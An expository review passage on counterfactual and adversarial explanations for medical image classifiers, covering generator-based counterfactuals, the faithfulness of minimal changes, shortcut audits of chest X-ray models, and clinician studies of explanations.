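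*Explaining 3D Computed Tomography Classifiers with Counterfactuals* (2025) extends the method to CT scans by altering a few slices at a time. For 77 scans with the finding, the average prediction fell from 0.24 to 0.15, still well above the average of 0.05 for scans without the finding.

### Translating pneumonia into healthy lungs

In *GANterfactual*, Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2022) train a CycleGAN instead of running a search for each patient. One of its two generators turns healthy films into pneumonia films, and the other does the reverse. Discriminators push both generators towards realistic output, and a further loss penalises them when translating a film there and back doesn't restore it. This second loss keeps the patient's anatomy roughly in place.

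A plain CycleGAN learns the difference between two sets of films without using the classifier. Mertes and colleagues therefore add a loss that measures how far the classifier's probabilities for a translated film are from complete certainty in the other class. They tested this on 2,972 films with an AlexNet classifier that was 91.7% accurate. The translated films changed the classifier's prediction 94.7% of the time with the extra loss and 37.8% of the time with the plain CycleGAN. With the extra loss, the success rate was 99.8% from healthy to pneumonia and 87.2% in the other direction. Nakajima's plain CycleGAN had a similar weakness.

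They then recruited 118 people online, only eight of whom had any experience in health care. Each person saw 12 films with one kind of explanation: an altered film, a LIME map or a map from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes relevance scores backwards through the network. A slider blended the original film into the altered film or the map. Participants predicted the classifier's answer, which was wrong for half of the films. Those with altered films did better than the other two groups by about 1.5 standard deviations. They were also more satisfied with the explanations. They trusted the classifier more than the LRP group did, but not significantly more than the LIME group did.

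However, the prediction task favoured the altered films because each one shows the class opposite to the classifier's answer. If moving the slider clears the lungs, a participant can infer that the classifier's answer was "pneumonia" without learning anything about how it reached that answer. The heat maps contained no such clue. Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary system, which highlights words when the model is right and punctuation when it is wrong, would help users in much the same way.

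Mertes and colleagues also asked participants to describe what the classifier relies on. The group shown altered films mentioned cloudy or clear lungs more often, and the researchers scored such answers as correct because cloudiness defines the pneumonia class in the data. This scoring assumes that the classifier learned to use cloudiness. A CycleGAN trained on the same two classes would produce cloudiness even if the classifier relied on something else, so participants could have scored well by describing the generator's changes.

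### Diffusion models

The best recent evidence of realism comes from photographs of the retina. Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals*, adapted a method that Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, had developed for everyday photographs. Their classifiers detect diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina from diabetes, and their diffusion model removes noise in 1,000 steps. To alter an image, the program

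1. adds the amount of noise that corresponds to step 500, which hides fine detail but leaves the overall structure;
2. estimates a slightly less noisy image with the diffusion model;
3. shifts this estimate in the direction that raises the probability of the target class, and back towards the original image;
4. repeats steps 2 and 3 until no noise remains.

Starting halfway and pulling the image back towards the original are both meant to preserve the patient's own blood vessels. Generating an image takes about a minute.

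A diffusion model does not remove the trade-off between an ordinary classifier's accuracy and a robust one's readable gradients, so Ilanchezian and colleagues use both classifiers. If the robust gradient points too far away from the ordinary one, they replace it with the closest direction inside a cone around the ordinary gradient. As long as every direction in the cone is less than 90 degrees from the ordinary gradient, a small step in the chosen direction still raises the ordinary classifier's confidence. However, the appearance of the lesions then depends partly on the robust classifier, which is not the one being explained.

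In an odd-one-out test, ophthalmologists and AI researchers could not distinguish altered retinal photographs from real ones, but they identified altered OCT scans (cross-sections of the retina) more often than chance. Experts could also diagnose the altered photographs about as well as real ones. These results show that the lesions look plausible to specialists.

Kelly and colleagues measured how much of the original image these methods preserve. They counted an altered image as a success only if it changed the classifier's answer and its distance from the original was within the 99th percentile of distances between different images in the collection. On brain scans, GANterfactual changed the classifier's answer for most images, but by Euclidean distance none of the altered images fell within that limit. Each was further from its original than almost any two real scans are from each other.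 The altered scans also closely resembled one another, as if the generator had learned one "tumour" picture and used it for every scan. MoPaDi, a diffusion method designed for pathology, sometimes replaced a skin lesion or brain scan with a completely different one.

The comparison may understate how well the generators can work. Kelly and colleagues ran both with default settings, and the brain scans came from only 110 patients, though hospitals often have small collections too. A generator needs far more than 110 patients' scans to learn what brains look like, whereas Kelly and colleagues' own method only copies pixel values from existing scans.

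A realistic picture is enough for some purposes, such as teaching, where the image only has to show the disease correctly. *Exploring the use of AI-generated counterfactual chest X-rays to enhance diagnostic learning* describes a study in which participants see a patient's real film and choose between two generated versions with other conditions. An explanation, by contrast, has to show what one particular classifier responds to, whether or not that is the disease.

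### Realism and faithfulness

Adding a generator can put features into the explanation that the classifier ignores. Suppose that a classifier responds only to the size of the heart, and that in the generator's training films large hearts and pacemakers often occur together. Let a be the change that enlarges the heart and b the change that adds a pacemaker, each of length 1 and at right angles to the other. If the generator has only one direction, (a + b)/√2, for drawing both, then g = a and

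J Jᵀ g = (a + b)/2.

The altered film shows a pacemaker as prominently as a larger heart, although the classifier gives the pacemaker no weight. Running the classifier on the altered film would not reveal this mistake, because the answer still changes. Finding the mistake would require erasing only the pacemaker and running the classifier again. Seah and colleagues believe their model had learned to use the pacemaker they found as a clue. They may be right, but the pacemaker could also have appeared without the model using it.

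The same doubt applies to the retinal study. The classifiers trained on 46,921 photographs, of which only 480 showed the two most serious stages of the disease. The diffusion model also trained on 1,521 photographs of severe disease from two other collections, and its training oversampled diseased eyes. It could therefore have learned much more than the classifiers about how severe lesions look, and could add details that the classifiers had never learned.

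A generator can also hide a feature that the classifier uses, as the smooth deformations of Peters and colleagues could. If the generator cannot produce the feature, the corresponding part of the gradient vanishes, and the search either fails or changes the classifier's answer in some other way. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot correctly represent features that the decoder cannot express.

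Woods and colleagues claim that their method has the advantage of showing features that come from the classifier alone. This is largely right, since no second network contributes to the search, and anything in the resulting image was either in the original or added by following the classifier's gradient. Odd-looking results can therefore be informative. Ilanchezian and colleagues note that pixel searches with robust classifiers turn diseased retinas "healthy" by covering the lesions with unnatural blood vessels. They count this as a failure of realism, but it also shows that the classifier classifies retinas with such vessels as healthy, which a diffusion model would tend to hide.

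Without a generator, a hospital with an ordinary classifier would get readable features only by replacing it with a robust one, which may rely on different evidence. With a generator, the hospital can keep its classifier, but the changes to the image also reflect what the generator has learned about radiographs.

Using one network for both the diagnosis and the drawing avoids the risk that a separate generator will add or hide features. *Conditional Diffusion Models are Medical Image Classifiers that Provide Explainability and Uncertainty* (2025) does this with a diffusion model. The model reconstructs the patient's image once for each possible class, assuming each time that the image belongs to that class, and reports the class with the smallest error. It can also redraw the image as another class, and in one example it reduced the fluid around both lungs on a chest X-ray. However, the hospital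 would again have to replace its existing classifier.

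## Does the change show what the network relied on?

Without a generator, the search changes the image only in ways that the classifier responds to. But the classifier may also have relied on features that the search left unchanged. Chapman-Rounds and colleagues make the strong claim that features that contribute a lot to the smallest change must also have contributed a lot to the original classification. They argue that if every feature were changed by the same amount, the features that did most to overturn the classification would be the ones that had done most to produce it.

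For a linear score, the change comes close to showing what the network relied on, because each pixel changes in proportion to its weight. A black pixel has the value 0, so it adds nothing to the "nodule" score whatever its weight. But if its weight is −0.1, brightening it would lower the score, so the smallest change that removes the answer "nodule" will brighten it. The pixel contributed to that answer only if darkness counts as evidence.

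Chapman-Rounds and colleagues support the claim by comparing their perturbations with LIME's weights. They used a random forest (a classifier in which many decision trees vote) and 2,000 points from an artificial data set with two features. With the sign reversed, the perturbations pointed in nearly the same direction as LIME's weights, with an average cosine similarity of 0.936 (1 means identical directions). On a second data set, which had a small cluster of one class inside the other class's region, the similarity fell to 0.688. There the perturbations were partly wrong, but they were also tiny, which was a sign of uncertain classification that LIME did not provide. Agreement with LIME is limited evidence because both methods describe how the output changes near one input and could miss the same things.

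### Two features, one change

Suppose that a network labels a film "nodule" only if roundness and brightness both exceed 0.5, and that a film has roundness 0.9 and brightness 0.6. The smallest change that removes the label lowers brightness by 0.1 and leaves roundness the same. A radiologist who saw only this change would conclude that the network relies on brightness alone. But lowering roundness to 0.5 would also have removed the label, so the decision depends on both features.

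Changing both features equally doesn't show which one the network relied on. Brightness reaches its threshold after a fall of 0.1, when roundness is still 0.3 above its own, so roundness appears to play no part. The change a feature needs reflects how far it is from its threshold, not how important it is to the network.

The result also depends on the units. If the brightness scale ran from 0 to 5 instead of 0 to 1, b would have to fall by 0.5 and a by only 0.4. The smallest change would then be to roundness, although the network and the film are the same. Pixels all share one scale, but a nodule's outline and its brightness involve different numbers of pixels, so altering one can still take a much smaller change than altering the other.

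### From change sets to sufficient sets

Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, worked out how much more information one needs. They define two kinds of feature set for a given input. If the features in a sufficient set keep their present values, the answer stays the same whatever happens to the other features. Changing the features in a change set can alter the answer while all the others stay the same. Both kinds of set are minimal, meaning that no feature can be left out. In the example, {a} and {b} are the change sets and {a, b} is the only sufficient set.

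Each kind of set determines the other. The sufficient sets are the minimal sets that share a feature with every change set, which mathematicians call minimal hitting sets. A sufficient set must share a feature with every change set, because otherwise one could alter the answer without touching the sufficient set. Conversely, any set that shares a feature with every change set guarantees the answer. If it didn't, some change to the remaining features would alter the answer, and those features would include a change set that the first set missed.

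A set needs both features to overlap with both {a} and {b}. Someone who had found only {b} would wrongly infer that brightness was sufficient. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) gives an example with the same structure, in which {1} and {4} are change sets and {1, 4} is a sufficient set. It also states that a feature belongs to some sufficient set if and only if it belongs to some change set. This result supports part of the claim by Chapman-Rounds and colleagues, because it means that a minimal change never includes an irrelevant feature, though it can omit relevant ones.

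This guarantee applies only if every altered feature is needed to change the network's answer. *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (2023) connects change sets with adversarial examples measured by L0, the number of altered features. An L2 search alters nearly every pixel, and many of those pixels could be reset without restoring the original answer.

The relation also requires changes towards every other answer. If the network can only report "nodule" or "no nodule", there is only one other answer. But if it can also report "pneumonia", the changes from "nodule" to "no nodule" are not enough to recover the sufficient sets, because some other change might lead to "pneumonia".

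An earlier paper by Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), *On Relating Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, proved a similar relation for all inputs at once. In that version an adversarial example corresponds to the nearest member of a whole collection of counterexamples. The paper also gives an algorithm for finding the explanations. Adapted to the single film above, it would run as follows:

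1. Begin with no features fixed. The answer can change, and the program finds the change set {b}.
2. The smallest set that overlaps with {b} is {b} itself. Fix b at 0.6 and check whether the answer can still change. It can, if a falls to 0.5, so the program adds {a}.
3. The smallest set that overlaps with both is {a, b}. With both features fixed the answer cannot change, so {a, b} is sufficient.

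An ordinary adversarial search stops after the first step.

Ignatiev and colleagues tried the algorithm on networks that distinguish handwritten 5s from 6s. They reduced the images to black and white and let only a chosen patch of pixels vary, 20 for a 5 and seven for a 6. The only way to turn the 5 into a 6 was to make all 20 pixels white, so leaving any one of them black was enough to keep the answer "5". A reader who saw only the altered digit could easily assume that the network needed all 20 black pixels.

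The patches were small because the calculation is hard. Both the checks and the search for a smallest hitting set are NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case, and the number of sets can grow exponentially. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) notes that modern solvers can often find hitting sets in practice, and that going through the change sets is often faster than searching directly for a smallest explanation. A radiograph patch with 65,536 pixels is a far larger problem than these small patches.

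For an ordinary network, the result might be useless even if one could compute it. The earlier linear classifier, for example, has weights of size 0.01 on all 65,536 pixels and a lead of 2 for "nodule". If every pixel is mid-grey, each can move by 0.5 in either direction and so reduce the lead by 0.005. Changing any 401 pixels can therefore reverse the answer. A sufficient set can leave out at most 400 pixels, so it contains 99.4% of the image.

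Limiting the size of the changes makes sufficient sets smaller. *Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand* (2024) shows that the same relation holds when changes must stay within a fixed distance. If neither roundness nor brightness may move by more than 0.2, {b} is the only change set and the only sufficient set. The smallest change therefore reveals every feature that matters very close to the film. Roundness also matters once the limit reaches 0.4. If the limit is below 0.1, no allowed change can alter the answer, so the sufficient set is empty. An explanation of this kind should therefore state its limit.

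### Several changes of nearly equal size

Suppose the film in the example had a = 0.61 and b = 0.60. The smallest change would lower brightness. A second exposure of the same patient might give a = 0.60 and b = 0.61, and the smallest change would then lower roundness. The explanations would point to different features even though the network treated the two films almost identically.

Some decisions have several change sets of the same size. *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists* (2021) describes a small classifier in which one decision has the change sets {1, 3} and {2, 3} and the sufficient sets {1, 2} and {3}. The same would happen in a network that reports a nodule when a spot is either sharp-edged, or both round and bright. If a spot has all three features, changing the decision requires removing the sharp edge and either the roundness or the brightness. A person who saw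 only one of these changes would miss a feature that the network uses.

Ignatiev and colleagues listed every change set for every instance in six tabular datasets, using ensembles of decision trees as the classifiers. The average number of sets per instance ranged from 2.0 to 66.8 across the datasets. The sets were small, averaging between 1.4 and 3.6 features, so each is easy to read but shows only a small part of the decision.

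Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, recommend giving people several different changes, which may be more informative than the single closest one. For a radiograph, one could run the search, hold the altered region fixed and then search the rest of the image, much like the second step of the algorithm above. This procedure requires a robust network, because with an ordinary one the second search would find speckle almost anywhere.

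Other methods hide the variety of possible changes. Chapman-Rounds and colleagues found at first that their perturbations changed when they retrained the system, because the search could settle on different minima. They then trained a second network to produce the perturbations directly, and two runs on handwritten digits agreed closely, with a cosine similarity of 0.95. This made the explanations more consistent, but there were still as many ways to change the classifier's answer as before.

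### Removing evidence or adding it

Chapman-Rounds and colleagues also trained a classifier to separate 3s from 8s. To turn an 8 into a 3, their method removed part of the strokes on the left, which had presumably contributed to the classification as an 8. To turn a 3 into an 8, it partly filled the gaps on the left. The original 3 had nothing in those places, so the change shows what the digit lacked. The gaps can be considered evidence for a 3, but a doctor who asks why the software reported a nodule usually wants to know what in the image led to the report.

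Woods and colleagues often use their altered photographs to identify what the originals lacked. They say that the network failed to recognise a tabby cat because its stripes and whiskers had too little contrast, and that a dog in another photograph would have needed a darker nose and eyes to be classified as a "redbone". These statements explain why the network did not predict another class, but they don't identify what supported the class it did predict.

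The same ambiguity can arise with two classes. The answer can change from "nodule" to "no nodule" because the altered image has less support for a nodule, which lowers the first score, or more support for its absence, which raises the second. Reporting both scores would suggest which happened but not prove it, because only the difference between them has a fixed meaning. The distinction can also be unclear in the image itself, since brightening the lung around a nodule reduces the nodule's contrast without changing the nodule.

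### Altered images unlike any real film

The search may also lead to an image that no scanner would produce. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, explains that this is likely because training images of different classes lie far apart. The nearest input with another label will therefore probably lie where the network had no training examples and has to extrapolate.

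The network's output for such an image is still a fact about the network, but two networks could classify every real film identically and have different decision boundaries in the empty region between the classes. The smallest change that alters the output would then differ between them because of chance differences in training that never affect a patient. Repeating the search on several networks trained in the same way would show how much of a change is due to chance, but not whether the original output depended on the part they have in common. Using a generator to make the altered film keeps it realistic, but the generator may add or hide features.

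### Explaining a different network

Readable adversarial explanations need a robust network, while a hospital will usually want the most accurate one. The two networks can label the same picture differently. The accuracy of the ordinary and the most robust CIFAR-10 networks of Woods and colleagues differed by nearly 24 percentage points, so the two must have labeled at least that share of the pictures differently. The robust network cannot explain the ordinary network's labels for those pictures.

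An explanation of one network may not apply to another, even if both give the same labels. If a hospital's marker appears on every film with a nodule and on no others, one network could respond only to the nodule and another only to the marker, and they would label the films identically. An explanation of the first network would then miss the second's reliance on the marker.

Chapman-Rounds and colleagues face the same problem because they compute perturbations from a surrogate, a network trained to imitate the classifier. On the 3s and 8s, the surrogate reproduced 98.3% of the answers given by the classifier, a random forest. They checked that the two altered digits they show also changed the forest's answer, which is a sensible minimum. If the classifier were an ordinary image network, they would also have to try other patterns of the same size, since a fragile network may change its answer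 for many reasons.

Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, object more broadly to explaining a neural network with a simpler model. They ask why anyone would use the network at all if the simpler model captures its decisions. One could raise a similar objection to using a robust network only for explanations. If the robust network is accurate enough, the hospital should use it for the diagnosis as well. Otherwise, its explanations describe a network that the hospital has rejected for diagnosis.

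### Are counterfactuals and adversarial examples the same thing?

Researchers disagree about faithfulness partly because they disagree about what the altered image is. Wachter and colleagues define a counterfactual explanation as a statement that a score would have been different if certain variables had been different and everything else had stayed the same. For example, a loan applicant with an income of £30,000 is told that an income of £45,000 would have secured the loan. Such a statement describes how the decision depends on facts outside the program but does not reveal the program's internal logic.

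Wachter and colleagues adapt this idea from the philosophy of knowledge. They say q explains a person's belief in p if, were q false, the person would not believe p. The belief need not be sensible. For example, someone might trust another person for being a Capricorn. By this standard, "with a brightness of 0.5 the network would have answered 'no nodule'" is a correct explanation of the network's answer for the two-feature film. It includes no claim about roundness, so it is weaker than the claim Chapman-Rounds and colleagues make.

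Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell accept that an adversarial example is "a counterfactual by a different name", but they see two differences in practice. Research on adversarial examples favours small changes to many variables, while a useful explanation should change only a few. Adversarial images also lie outside the space of real images, so they do not describe possible worlds.

Browne and Swift reject both distinctions. They point out that the two searches solve the same problem, which is to find the closest x′ that the network assigns to another class. The linear case supports them. Minimising the penalised objective λ(f(x′) − y′)² + ‖x′ − x‖² for a score with weights w gives

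δ = λm w / (1 + λ‖w‖²), where m = y′ − f(x).

This is parallel to w for every λ. With y′ = 0, it approaches the smallest adversarial perturbation as λ grows.

Browne and Swift argue that changing few variables does not make an image explanatory either, because single-pixel attacks are visible and can fool a network but explain nothing. Adversarial images also cannot be dismissed as impossible in the real world, because they still work after someone prints and photographs them. The two think explanations differ from adversarial examples in what the input variables mean. People understand income and age, but the redness of one pixel does not help them understand why an image shows a building. Browne and Swift therefore conclude that researchers must find meaningful variables inside the network, such as a unit that responds to hubcaps, and describe the change in those terms. But many units found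 so far respond to unrelated things, such as both cats and cars.

Their diagnosis fits ordinary networks well. But they also claim that changes to pixels cannot reveal the factors that people consider relevant, and the dogs and car doors that appear in images altered for robust networks are evidence against that. Individual pixels are just as meaningless in these images as in those altered for ordinary networks, but a person can still recognise a pattern in them. The person has to interpret that pattern, however, and may do so wrongly.

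Freiesleben argues that adversarial examples and counterfactuals differ by definition, because only adversarial examples must be misclassified. He imagines a classifier that is always right. It has no adversarial examples, but among the images it labels 9, the one closest to a given 3 is still a counterfactual. His second, less important distinction is that a counterfactual must be as close as possible to the original image, while an adversarial example only has to be close enough.

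He also considers defining adversarial examples and explanations by their purpose, since attackers want to hide a change and explainers want to show it, but he objects that these purposes overlap. An attacker may want a realistic image, and an applicant may use an explanation to trick the bank, for instance by claiming to own two more pets.

On this definition, the same search can produce either kind of result. If the altered radiograph no longer shows a nodule, "no nodule" is correct and the image is not an adversarial example. If the nodule is still there under a layer of speckle, "no nodule" is wrong and the image is adversarial. Experts may disagree about the right label when a nodule is very subtle. The annotators for Woods and colleagues made nearly the same distinction when they marked altered films "unchanged".

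Freiesleben's distinction is the clearest of these, but it doesn't settle whether an explanation is faithful. Whether people would give the altered film the same label as the network is a fact about the film, and a misclassified film can show exactly what the network responds to. His requirement of closeness matters more here. In one of his examples, a loan applicant sees an altered application with a different gender, although changing the gender had no effect on the decision. The applicant would naturally think gender was a cause. Explanations made with a large change budget face a similar objection because they go past the decision boundary, although a gradient search will not normally alter a feature that has no influence anywhere along its path.

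### Tests with a known answer

However the dispute about definitions is settled, an explanation is hard to check when nobody knows what the network used. One solution is to train a network whose evidence is known. Researchers could add a small bright marker to most of the training films with nodules and few of those without, then see whether the explanation identifies the marker.

Ignatiev and colleagues ran a version of this test by accident in 2020. They trained an ensemble of 100 decision trees to separate real handwritten digits from fakes made by a generator, and it was 80% accurate on new images. Two standard measures of importance, including the widely used SHAP, marked pixels at the edge and in the middle of the image without showing why they mattered. Ignatiev and colleagues then listed the one-pixel changes that altered the classifier's answer, and many of these were at the edge.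 The generator had left a few grey pixels at the edges of its fakes, which are rare in real digits, and the classifier had evidently learned to use them.

This is encouraging, because a feature that can change the answer by itself belongs to every sufficient set. However, nobody had planted the defect, and the classifier was not a neural network. Ignatiev and colleagues also don't report measuring how far accuracy fell when the grey pixels were erased from all the fakes, which would have shown how much the classifier depended on them. On 100 images, the pixels in the smallest change sets included 40% of SHAP's most important ones, compared with about 8% expected by chance. The two methods clearly overlap, but neither can serve as the ground truth for judging the other.

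A deliberate test must first establish that the network uses the marker, since a network may not use a planted feature. The simplest way is to add or remove the marker in test films and measure how much the output changes. A control network, trained on films where the marker appears at random, would show how often the search alters a conspicuous square even when it is unrelated to the diagnosis. The score could be the share of the squared perturbation that falls on the marker. For a planted shift in brightness, which has no location, the score could instead be the cosine similarity between the perturbation and the shift.

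The way the network combines the marker with the nodule affects what the search should find. For a film that has both, the predictions are:

| What the network needs for "nodule" | Smallest change to "no nodule" | Likely misreading |
|---|---|---|
| The marker | Removes the marker | None |
| Either the marker or the nodule | Removes both | The network needs both |
| Both the marker and the nodule | Removes whichever is cheaper | The network ignores the other |

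A test with only the first kind of network would therefore make the method look better than it is. The third kind is the hardest. Erasing a marker of 100 pixels that is 0.5 brighter than its surroundings takes a change of length 5, while fading 400 nodule pixels by 0.05 takes a change of length 1. The search would fade the nodule and leave the marker because that change is smaller, so the explanation would look medically sound but miss the shortcut.

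One can still test a particular explanation of a network already in use, although nobody can plant a marker in its training films. If the search fades a spot and there is also a marker in the corner, a technician could prepare four versions of the film: one with both features, one with only the spot, one with only the marker, and one with neither. If the network reports a nodule only when both are present, it needs both, whichever one the search altered. If it reports a nodule whenever the marker is present, the spot makes no difference on films that carry the marker. The test requires that someone already suspects the marker, and that the edited films look natural enough that the network does not respond to the editing. Ten suspected features would require 1,024 versions, which a computer can classify quickly once someone has made them.

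## Use and limits in the clinic

A hospital checking a classifier before use can gather many films with known diagnoses, edit them and run the network again. In such an audit, an explanation is useful if it suggests what to test next, and a wrong suggestion wastes only some time. A radiologist reading one patient's film has a report of "nodule, 88%" and perhaps a few minutes, and may have to act on the explanation without testing the network further.

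### Auditing a network before use

The best-documented faults in chest X-ray classifiers come from differences between hospitals. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 radiographs from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared on 34.2% of the Mount Sinai radiographs but only 1.2% of the NIH ones, so the hospital alone was a good clue to the diagnosis.

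A network trained on films from NIH and Mount Sinai had an area under the ROC curve (AUC) of 0.931 on new films from both and 0.815 on the Indiana films. The first figure overstates how well the network reads films, since ranking them by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. Within each hospital, the network's AUC was only 0.805 (Mount Sinai) and 0.733 (NIH).

To test whether networks exploit this clue, Zech and colleagues drew five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Pneumonia affected 5% of the patients in every set, but they divided the cases between the hospitals differently:

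| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC on new films from both | AUC on Indiana films |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The easier it was to predict the diagnosis from the hospital alone, the better the networks did on films from the hospitals they were trained on and the worse they did on films from Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of those films showed pneumonia, but the pattern is the same in both directions.

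Zech and colleagues also trained another network to identify the hospital each film came from, and it was correct for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai films. Its heat maps marked a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image. The maps show that the token was available as a clue, but not that the pneumonia networks used it. The evidence that those networks used the hospital as a shortcut comes from the five training sets. Erasing the token would not have removed the shortcut, since on average 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH film were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

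In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) tested the suspected features on the classifier itself. They copied the design of several published COVID-19 classifiers, which were trained on positive films from one source and negative films from another. In their version, the positives came mostly from figures in scientific papers and the negatives from ChestX-ray14, so any systematic difference between the two sources predicted the label perfectly. The classifiers did well on new films from these sources but lost half their performance on films from Spain.

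Heat maps sometimes marked the lungs, but also the letters that show left and right, arrows, the edges of the image and the shoulders. DeGrave and colleagues then trained image generators to turn negative films into positive ones and back. The generators made the lungs hazier or clearer, as a radiologist would expect, but they also added or removed markers and altered the borders. The classifiers reliably gave the altered films the opposite label. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that the generators had altered most of the features the classifiers used. That conclusion is too strong, because a change of label shows only that the alterations together were enough to change it, and a generator trained on two collections will alter whatever differs between them, whether or not the classifiers use it.

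Their editing tests are better evidence. When they swapped the left-right markers between a positive and a negative film, the predicted odds of COVID-19 moved in the expected direction, and significantly more than when they swapped random patches of the same size. Moving the collarbones to the top edge of the film raised the predicted odds. The classifiers therefore used the markers and the patient's position, at least partly.

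### What explanations add to testing elsewhere

In both studies, testing on films from another hospital exposed the fault without any explanation of the classifier's decisions, but a fall in performance does not show what caused it. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) reported that a COVID-19 classifier had an AUC of 0.76 on one set of patients and 0.67 on another from the same institution. They tried four strategies to investigate the difference, including retraining on the second set and redrawing the training sample 200 times. Heat maps and altered films gave DeGrave and colleagues a short list of possible causes that they could check by editing the films.

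A shortcut that works on both the training films and the outside films causes no drop in performance. DeGrave and colleagues found that patient position also differed between positive and negative films in the Spanish collections, so some of the performance that remained there may have come from that difference. They warn that testing on outside films may therefore be insufficient. Explanations contributed less to their other examples, the patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam. They showed that networks could recognise both by training networks to do so.

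Explanations can also fail to reveal an obvious fault. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell emergency department films from inpatient films with 100% accuracy. The departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the emergency films had inverted colours, with air shown white. Zech and colleagues noticed this only when they looked through the films themselves.

A later audit, *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023), replaced explanations with networks that each detect one kind of shortcut, such as a difference in sharpness. If such a network can separate the positive films in a collection from the negative ones better than chance, the collection contains that shortcut. The audit found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, an early public collection assembled by computer scientists, and none in three collections curated by medical professionals.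 The method takes few resources and gives a clear answer, but only about shortcuts that someone has thought of. It also tests the films rather than a finished classifier.

An altered image could reveal a shortcut that nobody had suspected. None of these audits used adversarial explanations, and the closest case is Nakajima's discovery that lung size might be a shortcut to the diagnosis. An auditor would run the search on many films, look for changes that recur outside the diseased area, and then edit those features to test them. A small sample could miss a rare shortcut. If a shortcut determines the classifier's answer on 2% of films, a random sample of 50 has a 64% chance of including at least one such film, and a sample of about 150 has a 95% chance.

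The need for a robust network is less of an obstacle in auditing a classifier for shortcuts than in explaining a particular diagnosis. If a hospital trains a robust network on the same films as its ordinary classifier, the altered images from the robust network may not show what the ordinary classifier uses. They can still show which shortcuts the films contain, as the heat maps did for the network Zech and colleagues trained to identify the hospital each film came from. The auditor can then edit films to test whether the ordinary classifier uses those shortcuts.

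### Helping a clinician with one patient

With a single patient, an explanation is most valuable when the software is wrong, because it might alert the clinician. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, a randomised study of 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The participants read case histories, with chest radiographs, of patients in acute respiratory failure and judged whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Some of the advice came from models with a deliberate bias, and about half of the participants saw image-based explanations with the advice. Their accuracy without advice was 73.0%, and it changed by the following numbers of percentage points:

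| Source of the advice | Advice alone | Advice with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The explanations recovered about two percentage points of the lost accuracy, a difference that could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, they explicitly highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. The participants were generalists, and radiologists might have noticed more, but the result suggests that a faithful explanation may not be a sufficient safeguard.

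*Care to Explain?* (Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues, 2024) compared local explanations, which point to part of the patient's X-ray, with global ones, which convey how the software reaches its diagnoses in general. In the study, 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, each read eight chest X-ray cases with advice from a simulated assistant, according to Applied Radiology's *Study Says Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions*. The type of explanation affected the physicians' accuracy and trust, even when they were unaware of this effect. Asking radiologists would therefore be a poor way to find out whether altered images influence them.

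Explanations sometimes help radiologists use AI advice. In an experiment in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, radiologists looked for lung lesions on 50 chest radiographs. Those who received explanations with the advice had a balanced accuracy of 83.8%, compared with 79.1% for those who received the advice alone. Both groups detected 90.4% of the disease. If balanced accuracy is the usual average of the results on diseased and healthy films, the share of healthy films correctly cleared was about 77% with explanations and 68% without. For nodule detection, that would mean fewer false alarms but no fewer missed nodules.

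No trial seems to have tested adversarial explanations with clinicians. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies from a search that ran to November 2025. Their list of 33 explanation methods includes counterfactual images, which five studies used, but not adversarial explanations. They judge that counterfactuals and other explanations by example are more promising than heat maps. But the largest study behind this judgement, the GANterfactual experiment, is weak evidence about radiologists because nearly all its participants were laypeople.

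Studies that gave clinicians heat maps had less encouraging results. Thirty-five neurosurgeons graded brain tumours correctly in 82.5% of cases on their own, 87.7% with a program's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heat map. The gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant. In an emergency department, 45 physicians received predictions with Grad-CAM maps during routine work and did not change their diagnoses.

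Only six of the 51 studies explicitly tested whether explanations protect clinicians from wrong advice. Two found a benefit, two found harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. In one of the two studies that found a benefit, clinicians saw evidence both for and against a diagnosis. Adversarial explanations could fit this format, because the search can alter an image to weaken or strengthen the finding. But the two altered images may be close to opposites, in which case they don't provide independent evidence.

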